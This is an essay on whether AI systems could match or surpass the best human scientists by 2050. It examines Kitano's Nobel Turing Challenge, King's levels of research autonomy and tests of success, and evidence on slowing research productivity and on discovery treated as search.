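# Whether AI can match or surpass the best human scientists by 2050

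## What the question asks and how success would be judged

Scientists have used artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s, when a Stanford program called DENDRAL began to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Since then, people have usually chosen the problem and used a computer for one part of it. In 2016 the biologist Hiroaki Kitano, chief executive of Sony AI, proposed that researchers build a machine to do the whole job well enough to earn a Nobel Prize. That proposal grew into the Nobel Turing Challenge, which has a deadline of 2050.

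Opinion is divided. For *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, Grove (2026) asked several laureates, including the Stanford biologist Michael Levitt, who said he was "completely blown away" by the past year's progress. According to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, many other researchers do not see how systems trained on existing human knowledge could add anything new to it. Some of this disagreement is about what AI can do, but some is about what the question means. A chemist who says yes with a single new drug in mind may not disagree with a physicist who says no while thinking of general relativity.

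### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Kitano's models were chess, the board game Go and RoboCup, three earlier efforts to build machines that could beat people. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997. RoboCup is a robot football competition that Kitano helped to found, and its organisers want a robot team to beat the World Cup winners by 2050.

The wording has changed over the years. Kitano (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, called for an AI system that could make "major scientific discoveries in biomedical sciences", of a kind "worthy of a Nobel Prize and far beyond". Kitano started with biomedicine because he thought the field had outgrown what human minds can take in. The English article gave no date, but a Japanese article from March 2016 already gave 2050 as the deadline and included the chemistry prize as a target alongside the one for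 medicine. A translation of the Japanese article accompanies Kitano's contribution to Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues, *Proposals from Visionary Council*, a set of ideas for the Japanese government's Moonshot research programme.

The name "Nobel Turing Challenge" came later, when supporters launched the challenge at a workshop in London in February 2020. The standard wording comes from *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021), which set 2050 as the date by which "AI Scientists", working "autonomously", should have made major discoveries and won a Nobel Prize. This version dropped the reference to biomedicine, though most of Kitano's examples still came from biology, and added the word "autonomously". Kitano had explained in the Moonshot proposal that requiring autonomy would prevent a team from reaching the target merely by building a good system for data analysis.

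Kitano divided the task into two goals. The first is a machine that does highly autonomous research at a scale that yields many discoveries. The second is a machine that chooses strategically what to study and can explain, in publications or by other means, why its results matter, what reasoning led to them, and what people might do with them. Kitano judged that a machine that met both goals would be almost comparable to a top human scientist.

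Kitano chose the Nobel Prize as a symbol because everyone has some sense of what it means, whereas a phrase such as "AI which makes scientific discoveries" is vague about the level intended. In 2021 Kitano added that one discovery would not be enough, since the aim was "a continuous flow of discoveries at scale". Critics tend to miss the same paper's disclaimer that Kitano was predicting only that some of the machines' discoveries would reach Nobel level, not that machines would make all major discoveries.

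The "Turing" in the name causes some confusion because the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 was one of imitation, in which a machine succeeds if its side of a conversation passes for a person's. In 2016 Kitano contrasted the new challenge with that test. He wanted a machine that exceeded human ability in one area, and argued that one merely on a par with people would not justify the investment. The Moonshot proposal then brought imitation back, with a version in which a machine wins the prize without anyone finding out that it is a machine. By 2021 Kitano was leaving open whether a successful machine would pass for a human scientist or make discoveries in some unfamiliar pattern. Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, drops imitation and asks for discoveries that survive experiment, replication or proof. That seems the better standard, because a machine can write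 like a professor without discovering anything.

### Kinds of scientific AI

King, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, built two of the first robot scientists and helps organise the Challenge, so this survey is not independent of it. Its classification is still useful, because people use "AI scientist" for very different things.

A **prediction system** is a model trained to output one kind of answer to a question people have defined. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, takes a protein's sequence of building blocks and outputs the protein's three-dimensional shape. People chose that problem, the form of the input and output, the training data and the measure of success. King thinks that making predictions valuable to science is not enough to make such a system a scientist.

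An **agent** plans and carries out multi-step tasks on a computer. It breaks a goal into parts, searches the literature, writes and runs code, checks the results and revises its plan. Most current agents rely on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They need not operate in the physical world. One such product, The AI Scientist, takes machine-learning research from an idea to a finished manuscript entirely in software, and King classifies it as an agent despite its name.

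A **self-driving laboratory** combines robotic equipment with software that uses the results of each round of experiments to choose the next, a cycle called a closed loop. It is usually used to find the best option within a range that people have set, such as the reaction conditions with the highest yield or the most active catalyst, and it can do this without stating a hypothesis.

An **AI Scientist**, in King's sense, uses existing knowledge to propose a hypothesis and works out what would follow if it were true. It then designs and runs physical or computational tests that could distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals, interprets the results and revises its beliefs. King counts Adam, a robot that investigated the functions of yeast genes in the 2000s, as the first AI Scientist.

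### Automation and autonomy

Automation is carrying out steps that people specified, while autonomy is deciding what to do next, including which question to pursue. A robot that runs ten thousand assays overnight from a fixed list is highly automated but has no autonomy. A program that decides to drop a line of enquiry because of one surprising result has some autonomy, even if a technician does all the pipetting.

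The founders of the Challenge do not apply the words in the same way. King describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Kitano describes Adam and its successor Eve as "highly automated, but not autonomous", because people had designed both the problem and the process in detail. Both descriptions fit the facts. Adam chose its experiments and did not choose its subject. King's survey offers a scale that makes room for such cases:

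| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runs calculations or searches on request | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a data set | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2 | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and step in repeatedly |
| 3 | Selects, runs and analyses experiments within a fixed question | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
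| 4 | Forms its own subsidiary questions and runs a research programme in a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the process of discovery |

The scale measures how much people intervene, not how good the science is. King points out that a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work.

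How people phrase their instructions also matters. Kitano gives the example of asking a machine to find a procedure that turns one type of body cell into another. That goal is hard but definite, and the machine can work out the method by itself. "Cure cancer" is too abstract, at least for early systems. Kitano also doubts that complete autonomy is possible, even for a machine that its owners let run freely, because their intentions will influence how they run it. If that is right, no machine could pass a test that allowed no human influence. Few human scientists would pass it either, because funders and supervisors decide so much for them.

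### Three readings of "match or surpass"

People who ask whether AI can match or surpass the best scientists may mean any of three things, and the answers can differ.

1. **Reading 1:** a machine does the decisive work in one finding of prize quality.
2. **Reading 2:** a machine makes such a finding without human direction.
3. **Reading 3:** machines produce a steady flow of findings, across fields, that are better than those of the best people.

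Reading 1 depends on the word "decisive", which has to mean more than "indispensable". Astronomers could not have found the moons of Jupiter without a telescope, but nobody credits the telescope with the discovery. King would give a machine substantive credit if it generated the essential hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, and produced the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it. Reading 1 is a little more lenient. It requires only one of those three contributions, but keeps the condition that the discovery would probably not have happened without the machine.

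Success under reading 2 requires about level 4 on King's scale. People may choose a broad field, fund the work and forbid dangerous experiments, but the machine must choose the specific question and work out for itself how to answer it. Scientific American reports a similar view from Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California who worked with Kitano and King to start the Challenge. In her view, an AI scientist would oversee the process from beginning to end and decide which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse.

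Reading 3 is by far the most demanding and also the vaguest. King observes that scientists already work with instruments, databases and programs, so comparing an unaided person with an isolated algorithm would be of little use. The fair comparison is between what machines find under their own direction and what the best scientists find with every tool they have, including AI. The standard machines must meet therefore rises as the tools improve.

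The Challenge lies somewhere between readings 2 and 3. Kitano calls for a continuous flow of discoveries from machines that outperform the best human scientist, which favours reading 3. The disclaimer about not making all major discoveries favours reading 2, as does the 2016 aim of superhuman ability in one limited area.

### Tests of success

Alfred Nobel's will says the prizes should go to those who "have conferred the greatest benefit" to humankind. Bengt Nordén, a chemist who once chaired the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told Scientific American that a discovery deserves the prize only if it is useful, has a great impact and makes further advances in understanding possible. Nordén's criteria apply to the finding, regardless of who or what made it, so they can serve as the measure of "prize quality" under every reading. But a discovery's impact and the understanding it leads to take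 time to show, which is one reason many years can pass before it wins a prize.

Winning an actual Nobel Prize would be a poor test. At present only living people, organisations and institutions can receive one, and a computer program is none of these. The *Special regulations for the award of the Nobel Peace Prize* expressly allow institutions and associations to receive that prize. When the Nobel committees honoured work on AI in 2024, the medals went to the people who had built the systems, including the researchers behind AlphaFold. A machine could meet all of Nordén's criteria and still be ineligible. Kitano suggested getting round the rules by treating the Challenge as practically achieved once the Nobel committee has to worry that a candidate might be a machine. That is ingenious, but it measures how well someone has hidden the machine as much as how well the machine does science.

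King sets out a fuller test, with nine criteria:

| Criterion | What would count as strong evidence |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Independent experiment, observation or proof |
| Novelty | A thorough search of earlier work, and a record made before the result was known |
| Autonomy | A complete log of human interventions |
| Generality | Good performance on new fields, instruments and tasks |
| Efficiency | A comparison of the whole process with human and algorithmic baselines |
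| Reproducibility | Replication at other sites and by other methods |
| Explanation | A controlled study showing that people perform better after learning the result |
| Safety | Adversarial tests, audits and a record of incidents |
| Significance | Assessment by independent experts and by the later course of science |

King would require a system to supply the decisive idea itself rather than retrieve it, to work with a high and well-documented degree of autonomy, and to repeat the achievement on more than one problem. Other groups would also have to confirm the result. Rediscovering a known law does not count, because the answer may have been in the training data. The strongest evidence comes from a problem that is still open, where the researchers write down the question, the available information, the system's set-up and the human contributions before anyone knows the outcome.

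Correctness, novelty, reproducibility and significance matter for all three readings. Autonomy separates reading 2 from reading 1, and generality matters most for reading 3. King sets no pass mark for any of the nine criteria, so two judges could still differ over a borderline case. The log of interventions would reduce their disagreement. It should show who selected the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, rescued the experiment when it failed and interpreted the data. It should also record how much each intervention mattered, since changing a bottle of reagent matters much less than providing the central insight.

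An invented case shows how the readings can give different answers. Suppose a team of malaria researchers wants to know how one species of the parasite lies dormant in the liver for months and then becomes active again. They give an AI system the question, their data and a robotic laboratory that can switch off genes and stain cells. The system proposes that the parasite responds to a signal involved in healing wounds in the liver, an idea that appears nowhere in the literature. It designs an experiment that would rule out the rival explanations, runs it and turns out to be right. Other laboratories confirm the finding, which leads to a drug that clears dormant infections, and biologists start to look for the same mechanism in other parasites.

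The finding meets Nordén's criteria because it is useful, has great impact and opens the way to further research. The team had been stuck for years until the machine supplied both the hypothesis and the decisive experiment, so the result passes reading 1. It fails reading 2 because people picked the question and fixed the range of possible experiments, which puts the system at level 3. The same finding would also have passed reading 2 if the team had asked only for research on infectious disease, and the system itself had noticed that relapses were unexplained and chosen to study them.

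Even reading 1 would be doubtful if the system had listed forty possible mechanisms, with the right one in nineteenth place, and an experienced parasitologist had picked it out and designed the experiment. The published paper might look much the same, so readers would need the log to tell whether the decisive step was the machine's proposal or the parasitologist's choice.

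## Kitano's argument that biology exceeds human cognition

Kitano's case for an AI scientist starts from the shortcomings of human scientists. In 2016 Kitano called scientific discovery a "cottage industry" that still depended on the intuition of individual researchers, who could not keep up with the huge amounts of data laboratories could produce. Kitano attributed this to five limits of human cognition and thought they were most harmful in biomedicine, where the systems under study are nonlinear and have many interacting parts.

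### The five limits

The information horizon is the limit on how much anyone can read. By 2016 researchers were publishing over a million papers a year, and experimental data were growing even faster. Kitano took the name from cosmology. The universe expands so quickly that light from some regions will never reach us, and similarly a biologist will never see much of what other biologists have found.

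Reading more papers would not be enough, because papers leave out details. Kitano called this the information gap and illustrated it with a sentence from the abstract of a 2000 paper on mating in yeast. According to the sentence, a protein called Msn5 responds to mating pheromones by exporting a complex of two other proteins, Far1 and Cdc24, from the cell's nucleus. To draw this process, a reader would also need to know where the complex goes, whether Msn5 is itself inside the nucleus, whether all forms of the complex leave, and whether all forms of Msn5 can export it. A yeast biologist can fill in some of this from general knowledge, often without noticing, but answering the questions about forms usually requires searching other papers and databases. Two readers may fill the gaps differently and end up with different accounts of the same experiment.

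Phenotyping can be inaccurate because its categories are too coarse. Phenotyping means describing and classifying biological abnormalities, such as diseases and the effects of mutations, and doctors and biologists mostly do it by judgement and consensus. Kitano drew a grid of two features of a condition, each divided into low, medium and high. The condition occupies an irregular patch on the grid. The medium-medium square covers most of the patch, but it also includes some people who do not have the condition and misses some who do. Real diseases vary along far more than two features. Kitano cited a European survey of rare diseases in which some patients had waited decades for a diagnosis and almost 40 per cent had first received a wrong one. Kitano proposed "extreme classification", which uses many more features and much finer categories, though people might then be unable to understand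 what a category meant.

Cognitive bias, as Kitano used the term, comes from having to think in words and symbols. Two people can describe one reality differently, or use the same words for different realities. Kitano quoted the philosopher Alfred Korzybski's remark that "the map is not the territory". For example, the protein "transforming growth factor beta" stops many kinds of cell from multiplying, so someone who knew only its name would look for the wrong effect.

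The minority report problem concerns results that disagree with the consensus. Suppose thirty laboratories find that a protein slows cell division and two find that it speeds it up. The two may have used contaminated samples, or they may have used an unusual type of cell in which the protein does speed up division, which could lead to a major discovery. Researchers would miss such discoveries if they ignored every outlier, but following up all of them would waste years on mistakes.

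Kitano later added limited stamina as a sixth human limitation. In *When robots become researchers*, an interview published by OIST, the Okinawa research institute where he has a laboratory, he said that a person can do a high-precision analysis perhaps ten or twenty times a day, whereas a machine could do a thousand a day for three years. This is true, but it supports his argument less than the other five limitations do, because ordinary laboratory automation already deals with boredom and fatigue.

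### The argument in steps

Kitano did not set the argument out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Understanding how living systems work, and how they go wrong, requires more information, in finer detail, than a human mind can handle.
2. This shortfall holds back discovery in biomedicine as a whole.
3. Machines can handle the information that people cannot.
4. They can do so even though the papers and data available to them are full of gaps and errors.
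5. Machines could therefore make major discoveries that people would miss or reach much later.

The first step is hard to dispute if it refers to one person's mind. The others need more support than the five limits provide.

### Individuals and communities

Scientists have always coped with the limits of individual minds by writing things down and dividing up the work. No biologist has read everything about yeast, but anyone can look up a yeast gene in a database within minutes. Kitano gave a good example in Foldit, an online game in which members of the public fold proteins. Its players, most of whom knew little biochemistry, worked out the structure of a retroviral enzyme. Kitano also asked how biomedicine could keep advancing when so many of its published results were false or impossible to reproduce, and answered that collective knowledge can uncover truths even through an error-prone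 process. That answer weakens the second step of the argument, since it means a community can succeed where each of its members would fail.

However, dividing the labour helps scientists handle the volume of literature more than it helps them connect findings. If half of an idea is in an immunology journal and the other half is in a soil chemistry journal, a database will hold both, but somebody still has to think of combining them. In 2021 Kitano pointed to work in which models trained only on older articles identified links between molecules and diseases a year or more before researchers discovered them. If such models are reliable, the literature contains discoveries that nobody has put together. This work supports Kitano's argument less if the models also proposed many false links.

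Adding people also does little to correct bias from language. Independent errors tend to cancel out across a large group, but members of a field learn the same terms from the same textbooks, so they are likely to make the same mistake. A community can ease most of the other limits by paying curators, repeating experiments and training more specialists. The limits make discovery slower and more expensive, which is a weaker claim than saying that biology is beyond human reach.

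### From "people cannot" to "machines can"

Nothing about machines follows from a human failure alone. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular afternoon a year from now, and a larger computer would not help, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they swamp the forecast. Some questions in biology may be like that. Kitano therefore needs separate grounds for thinking that a machine would do better, and they vary from limit to limit:

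| Limit | What a community can do | What a machine could add |
|---|---|---|
| Information horizon | Build databases, write reviews, specialise | Process the whole literature and compare distant fields |
| Information gap | Make authors report details in a standard form | Notice what is missing, though it may take an experiment to supply it |
| Inaccurate phenotyping | Agree on finer definitions and measurements | Find patterns across many features, given enough patients |
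| Bias from language | Little, where everyone shares the same terms | Work directly from measurements, though training on text brings the bias back |
| Minority reports | Repeat the disputed experiment | Keep track of every outlier and suggest which to test first |

The machine's advantage is clearest for the information horizon. Kitano had an early example in 2016. In a project with two American medical centres, IBM's Watson system had analysed the medical literature and helped to identify new sites where cells chemically modify p53, a protein that suppresses cancer.

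Phenotyping is less straightforward, because finer categories need more patients as well as more computing. Ten features with three levels each give 59,049 possible combinations. With nine levels, the number in Kitano's finer scale, there are almost 3.5 billion, and most would never occur in any patient. A machine would have to find regularities that hold across many combinations. Kitano expected deep learning to do this by training many-layered networks to find useful features in data. That hope is reasonable for common diseases, but a disease with forty known patients may not provide enough data for any method.

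Kitano's more ambitious answer was exploration-driven search, in which a machine tests as many hypotheses as possible without first ranking them by expected importance. The five limits do not justify this proposal, so it needs a separate argument.

### Learning from a faulty literature

A machine that learns biology from published papers starts with the same gaps and errors as a human reader. If no paper records whether every form of Msn5 can export the complex, the machine cannot find out by reading. It might guess from similar proteins, as a biologist would, but the guess could then be mistaken for an established fact.

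In the 2016 article, Kitano referred to a "twilight zone" in which nobody can be sure which findings are correct, and said that AI systems would have to reason there. In 2021 Kitano described a way to do this with competing knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a network whose points represent genes, proteins, diseases and so on, and whose links are statements about how they are related. Kitano proposed converting every published statement into this form, unless it was obviously wrong, and splitting the graph whenever the evidence conflicted.

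Suppose the graph contains the claim that protein A switches on gene B, and a new experiment finds that it does not. The system splits the graph into two internally consistent versions, one for each interpretation, and further conflicts can split these again. If a later experiment shows that A switches on B only in starved cells, both earlier results were right in their own context, so the system merges the two versions and adds the condition. Other evidence might instead rule out one version. Until that happens, the system keeps both and adjusts the probability it assigns to each. It also records how each hypothesis has been tested, and if an assumption changes, it re-evaluates whatever depended on it.

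Kitano also wanted the system to construct arguments for and against each claim. A claim might fail because someone fabricated or mismeasured the data, the data do not justify the interpretation, the claim is too broad, or there is a good rebuttal to the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

This is a good reply to the minority report problem. Human reviewers tend to settle on one account and forget the rest, whereas Kitano's system would preserve an unpopular result until some evidence settled the dispute. But an error that nobody has contradicted causes no split, and neither does a missing fact, so the sentence about Msn5 would enter the graph with its gaps unfilled. The number of versions is also a worry, because twenty unrelated disputes with two sides each allow more than a million combinations, and biology has far more than twenty. Kitano pointed to existing methods for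 reasoning from contradictory assumptions, but did not show that they would work at this scale.

The reply is more convincing about laboratory work. Kitano expected automated equipment to run the tests that decide between rival versions and to record every step of an experiment, which would make results easier to reproduce. A system that can do experiments as well as read isn't limited to what the literature contains, so it has a chance of filling the gap about Msn5.

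### Evidence from research productivity

If knowledge has outgrown the people who produce it, research should become harder as knowledge accumulates. The economist Jones (2009) gave the account closest to Kitano's in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, arguing that each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything new. Innovators respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly, but each can then do less alone, so they rely more on teams. Patent records fit this pattern, since inventors' age at first invention, specialisation and team size have all risen. Even *Against the burden of knowledge*, an online essay whose title opposes the thesis, lists similar trends in science, including a rise in the age at which Nobel laureates do their best work.

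This evidence does concern cognition, because Jones describes how people learn at a limited rate while the amount to learn keeps growing. It also shows the scientific community adapting, though with drawbacks. Some of the trends may have other causes, however. Teams also grow because equipment is expensive, and young researchers may start late because permanent jobs are scarce.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, took a broader measure, treating growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. (This Jones is Charles Jones, a different economist.) Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computer chip density. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each is less than an eighteenth as productive. Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*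 quotes a passage saying that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years. At that rate, steady growth would require research effort to double over the same period.

These figures show that output per researcher has fallen, but not that the limits of human cognition are the cause. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, notes that Bloom and colleagues mainly measured the slowdown itself, despite their paper's title. Income per person in the United States grew by about 2.5 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 and has grown by about 1.4 per cent a year since 2000, while the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s. Ritter lists several possible explanations. Researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries, the burden of knowledge may be growing, funding agencies and universities may be working badly, or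 the problem may lie in the markets that turn ideas into products. Longer training cannot fully explain the slowdown, because the number of people doing research has risen steeply even after adjusting for the extra years of study.

Of these explanations, only the burden of knowledge is about cognition. The size of atoms limits chip engineers however clever they are, and a badly run funding agency would slow down even brilliant scientists. Moore's Law also has little to do with biology.

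### The dispute over disruptive science

A third body of evidence seemed for a while to be the most dramatic. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in Nature that papers and patents had become far less "disruptive". Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, put the reported fall at around 90 per cent for work published between 1945 and 2010. The measure was the CD index, which uses citations to judge whether a paper replaced earlier work or built on it. Count the later papers that cite the paper but none of its references (F), those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references (B), and those that cite only its references (R). Then:

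CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

With F = 6, B = 2 and R = 12, the index is 4/20, or 0.2. The index ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a paper seems to have made its predecessors irrelevant.

A paper with no recorded references scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, since B and R must both be zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 972,000 papers with a score of 1 in the data behind the 2023 study. A software bug had left them out of a chart, but they were still in the analysis. The researchers randomly sampled 100 such papers with no recorded references from SciSciNet, an open database, and found that 93 per cent did have references in the original document. The share of these faulty records had fallen over time, so older science looked more disruptive than it was. When they removed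 all papers with a score of 1, almost all of the decline disappeared for papers, and much of it for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used a poor database. SciSciNet included editorials, obituaries and children's books, which legitimately have no references. Web of Science, the main database in the 2023 study, properly recorded the references for 45 of the 48 sampled papers it contained. Park and colleagues applied the critics' statistical correction to the Web of Science data and still found that disruptiveness fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is nearly the difference between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131.

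Nature published the critique and the reply in August 2026. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. The 2023 study found that the average for the physical sciences fell from 0.36 to zero, so there could be a real fall of about 0.08 even if most of the original decline is an artefact. The critics' title in Nature, as given by Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was also milder than their preprint's, stating that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the remaining disagreement because Park's team was not allowed to share the Web of Science data, as Curry and Waltman point out.

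Even a real fall in the disruption index might not mean a fall in innovation. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) are among those who blame the fall on citation inflation. As papers' reference lists grow longer, later papers become more likely to cite something on those lists, which lowers the index even if the science is as original as ever. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, their reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the measure outright.

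The disruption studies therefore give Kitano's argument little support. Park's team did attribute the decline partly to scientists drawing on a narrower range of earlier work, as people who cannot read everything might be expected to do. But scientists whose careers depend on publishing quickly would also stay close to what they know. Breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of the literature, according to INSEAD, Park's business school, so average disruptiveness could have fallen simply because researchers publish more routine work.

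How much AI could do about any slowdown depends on its cause. If the cause is the burden of knowledge, AI has a large advantage, because developers can train a system once and copy it, whereas every new biologist has to start from the beginning. If the easy discoveries have already been made, AI faces the same hard problems as people and gains only by working on them faster or more cheaply. If grant committees or clinical trials cause the delay, even a brilliant hypothesis from AI will take as long to fund or test as one from a person.

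## The argument that machines can search where people cannot

Kitano's positive case for machines starts from a 2021 description of discovery as a search through possible hypotheses, followed by optimisation, which means improving on whatever the search finds. If that is what scientists do, a machine that searches faster and more widely should discover more.

### Discovery as search and optimisation

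The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who described scientists as problem solvers. Kitano illustrated the idea with two discoveries that won Nobel Prizes.

Shinya Yamanaka shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Medicine for turning ordinary mouse cells back into stem cells like those of an early embryo, which can grow into any tissue. He had a clear goal, searched a database for genes that might cause this change, and narrowed the candidates to four through experiments. Kitano thought this approach would suit a machine well.

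The other example began with a mistake. Chemists had always obtained polyacetylene, a simple polymer, as a black powder. Shirakawa recalls in his biographical note for the Nobel Foundation, *Hideki Shirakawa*, that in 1967 a visiting scientist used a thousand times too much catalyst and got ragged pieces of film instead. Shirakawa checked one reaction condition after another until he found the cause. In 1976, at the University of Pennsylvania, he and a colleague added bromine to the film, and its electrical conductivity increased ten-million-fold. Rasmussen points out that Shirakawa suspected the mistake came from a missing or misread "m" in "mmol", while his two fellow laureates blamed a language problem. Kitano saw the accident as a random step outside the usual range of conditions, one that a machine could take on purpose. He expected automated laboratories to try conditions that differ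 from the normal ones by a factor of a thousand.

But trying the odd condition was only part of the discovery. A machine that measured only the yield of powder would have recorded a failed run. Shirakawa was studying how the polymer forms, and the film became a conductor only because the chemist Alan MacDiarmid happened to see it and invited him to Pennsylvania. *SHELDON* (2026), which presents an AI system for scientific reasoning, draws on an older idea of the psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar that scientists search among experiments as well as hypotheses. With few observations, the system can explore only a small part of the hypothesis space, and new observations let it explore other parts. The film was one such observation. To repeat Shirakawa's success, a machine would have to vary both what it mixes and what it measures.

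### The horizon problem

Scientists usually pick the projects that seem most likely to lead to something important. Kitano called this the value-driven approach and proposed exploration-driven search as the alternative, in which a machine would try to maximise its chance of making any discovery, however minor. Some of the results would turn out to be major or lead to major ones. Kitano had a precedent in genomics, where biologists used to measure the genes they already suspected. Once they had machines that could measure everything, they found things they had not been looking for, such as large amounts of RNA that carries no instructions for making proteins.

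The main reason not to rank hypotheses is the horizon problem. A chess program that looks six moves ahead will reject a sacrifice that pays off on the eighth. Similarly, a scientist who always takes the most promising next step will reach a major discovery if each step towards it looks more important than the last, but will turn back if some of the steps look worthless.

Yamanaka's career shows how this can happen. *The Winding Road to Pluripotency* (Yamanaka, 2012) describes a project to lower cholesterol by making a gene more active in the livers of mice. The mice developed liver tumours, and while looking for the reason, Yamanaka found another gene. Embryonic stem cells turned out to need this gene to keep their ability to become any tissue, so he moved into stem cell research. Later his team disabled a gene called Fbx15, expecting the embryos to die, and was disappointed to get apparently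 normal mice. But those mice later provided the test that made the prize-winning experiment possible. The team had put a drug-resistance gene in place of Fbx15, which is active only in embryonic stem cells and early embryos. If an ordinary cell from one of these mice survived the drug, it had probably begun to return to an embryonic state.

Nobody ranking projects by expected importance would have given the work on those mice a high score. Yamanaka followed results that contradicted his expectations, which took him beyond what he could have predicted without having to test everything. His supervisors encouraged him to do this even when the results contradicted their own expectations.

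A machine can do something similar. The system in *AutoDiscovery* (2025) proposes hypotheses, tests them by running code on data, and favours lines of enquiry that produce surprising results, meaning results that greatly change its estimate of whether a hypothesis is true. The paper compares it, using the same language model throughout, with a greedy search, which always builds on the highest-scoring hypothesis so far, and a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best and drops the rest. *AutoDiscovery* found more surprises than either, and did so more efficiently, because it also went back to lines of enquiry it had hardly tried. It still ranks them by surprise, and a surprising result may be trivial. But the comparison suggests that a machine can avoid some of the dangers of a narrow search without testing every hypothesis.

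### The hypothesis dependency tree

Kitano also proposed a hypothesis dependency tree to explain how minor findings could add up to a major one. Each hypothesis in the tree rests on simpler ones that the machine can test first.

Suppose a tumour has stopped responding to a drug. One explanation is that its cells pump the drug out. Another is that the protein the drug attacks has changed and a backup signal keeps the cells growing. The first explanation requires a certain regulator protein to be active and the pump to bind the drug. In the second, the change in the protein requires the same regulator to be active and to act on that protein's gene, while the backup signal requires an overactive receptor on the cell's surface. The machine tests these molecular claims and uses the results to judge the explanations. The regulator is a good one to test first because both explanations depend on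 it. If the receptor is normal, the second explanation fails and only the first is left.

In an exhaustive search, each point on the tree would hold a set of hypotheses, such as every protein that could be the pump. The machine would test and score them all. Few biologists would spend a month finding out whether an obscure protein binds a particular drug, but the answer might later support a very important hypothesis.

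Some biological behaviour, such as a sudden switch between two stable states, arises only from a whole network of molecules, so testing the parts is not enough. In those cases Kitano wanted the machine to reconstruct the network and analyse its behaviour mathematically, which is much harder to automate.

### The lesson from chess and Go

Critics might object that brute force is too inefficient for science and that asking the right question matters more. Kitano replied that AI researchers once said much the same about chess. In the Moonshot proposals, Kitano and colleagues also responded to the complaint that major discoveries come from where nobody expects them. Kitano suspected that this belief might itself be a cognitive bias, because scientists think they can explain many phenomena that they have never properly tested.

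Deep Blue's victory at chess was the first piece of evidence, but Kitano put more weight on Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, learned from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves, learned entirely from self-play, and became stronger than both the best people and AlphaGo. Kitano concluded that AlphaGo had stayed close to human styles of play, while AlphaGo Zero was free to explore the whole space of possible positions. Scientists' knowledge might confine a search in the same way.

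AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can surpass people without copying them, but it still had to rank its options. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer could examine more than a tiny fraction of the positions. AlphaGo Zero learned to estimate which moves were promising and concentrated its search on those. Deep Blue also scored positions to choose its moves. In Kitano's terms, both programs were value-driven, and AlphaGo Zero had learned its values from experience. The history of games is therefore better evidence for machines that acquire good judgement than for machines that do without it.

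King also argues that science suits machines because it is abstract, like chess and Go, and its problems are narrow. A machine studying an enzyme needs to know about that enzyme and its surroundings, but not about unrelated subjects such as politics. King adds that although measurements may be noisy, no opponent is trying to mislead the machine, as one might in business or war.

These advantages help more in solving a problem than in choosing one. King counts the ability to identify questions that are "important rather than merely tractable" among the strengths people still have over machines. And although nature doesn't deliberately deceive scientists, contaminated samples can still mislead them. When Yamanaka saw the first reprogrammed cells, he suspected contamination and had the experiment repeated several times.

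### Three differences from games

Kitano accepted that science differs from games in three ways and tried to show that each difference was manageable.

**The space of hypotheses is open-ended.** Go has a vast but finite number of positions, whereas nobody can list every possible hypothesis. Kitano proposed starting with hypotheses of one form, about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes, because everything in biology depends on interactions between molecules. That makes the problem fairly well defined, and the machine could move on to cells, organs and general principles later.

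This is a sensible way to begin, but it means people have decided where to look. Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II*, examined 14 examples of automated or computer-assisted discovery and found that in every one, people had assumed that a good solution lay within the limits they had set. Coley and colleagues thought brute-force search was not even well defined for spaces that are practically infinite. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes exploration, which tests options a system can already reach, from discovery, which produces hypotheses previously out of its reach. A machine could test every molecular mechanism on its list without producing a different kind of explanation. Kitano acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether massive search could produce new concepts.

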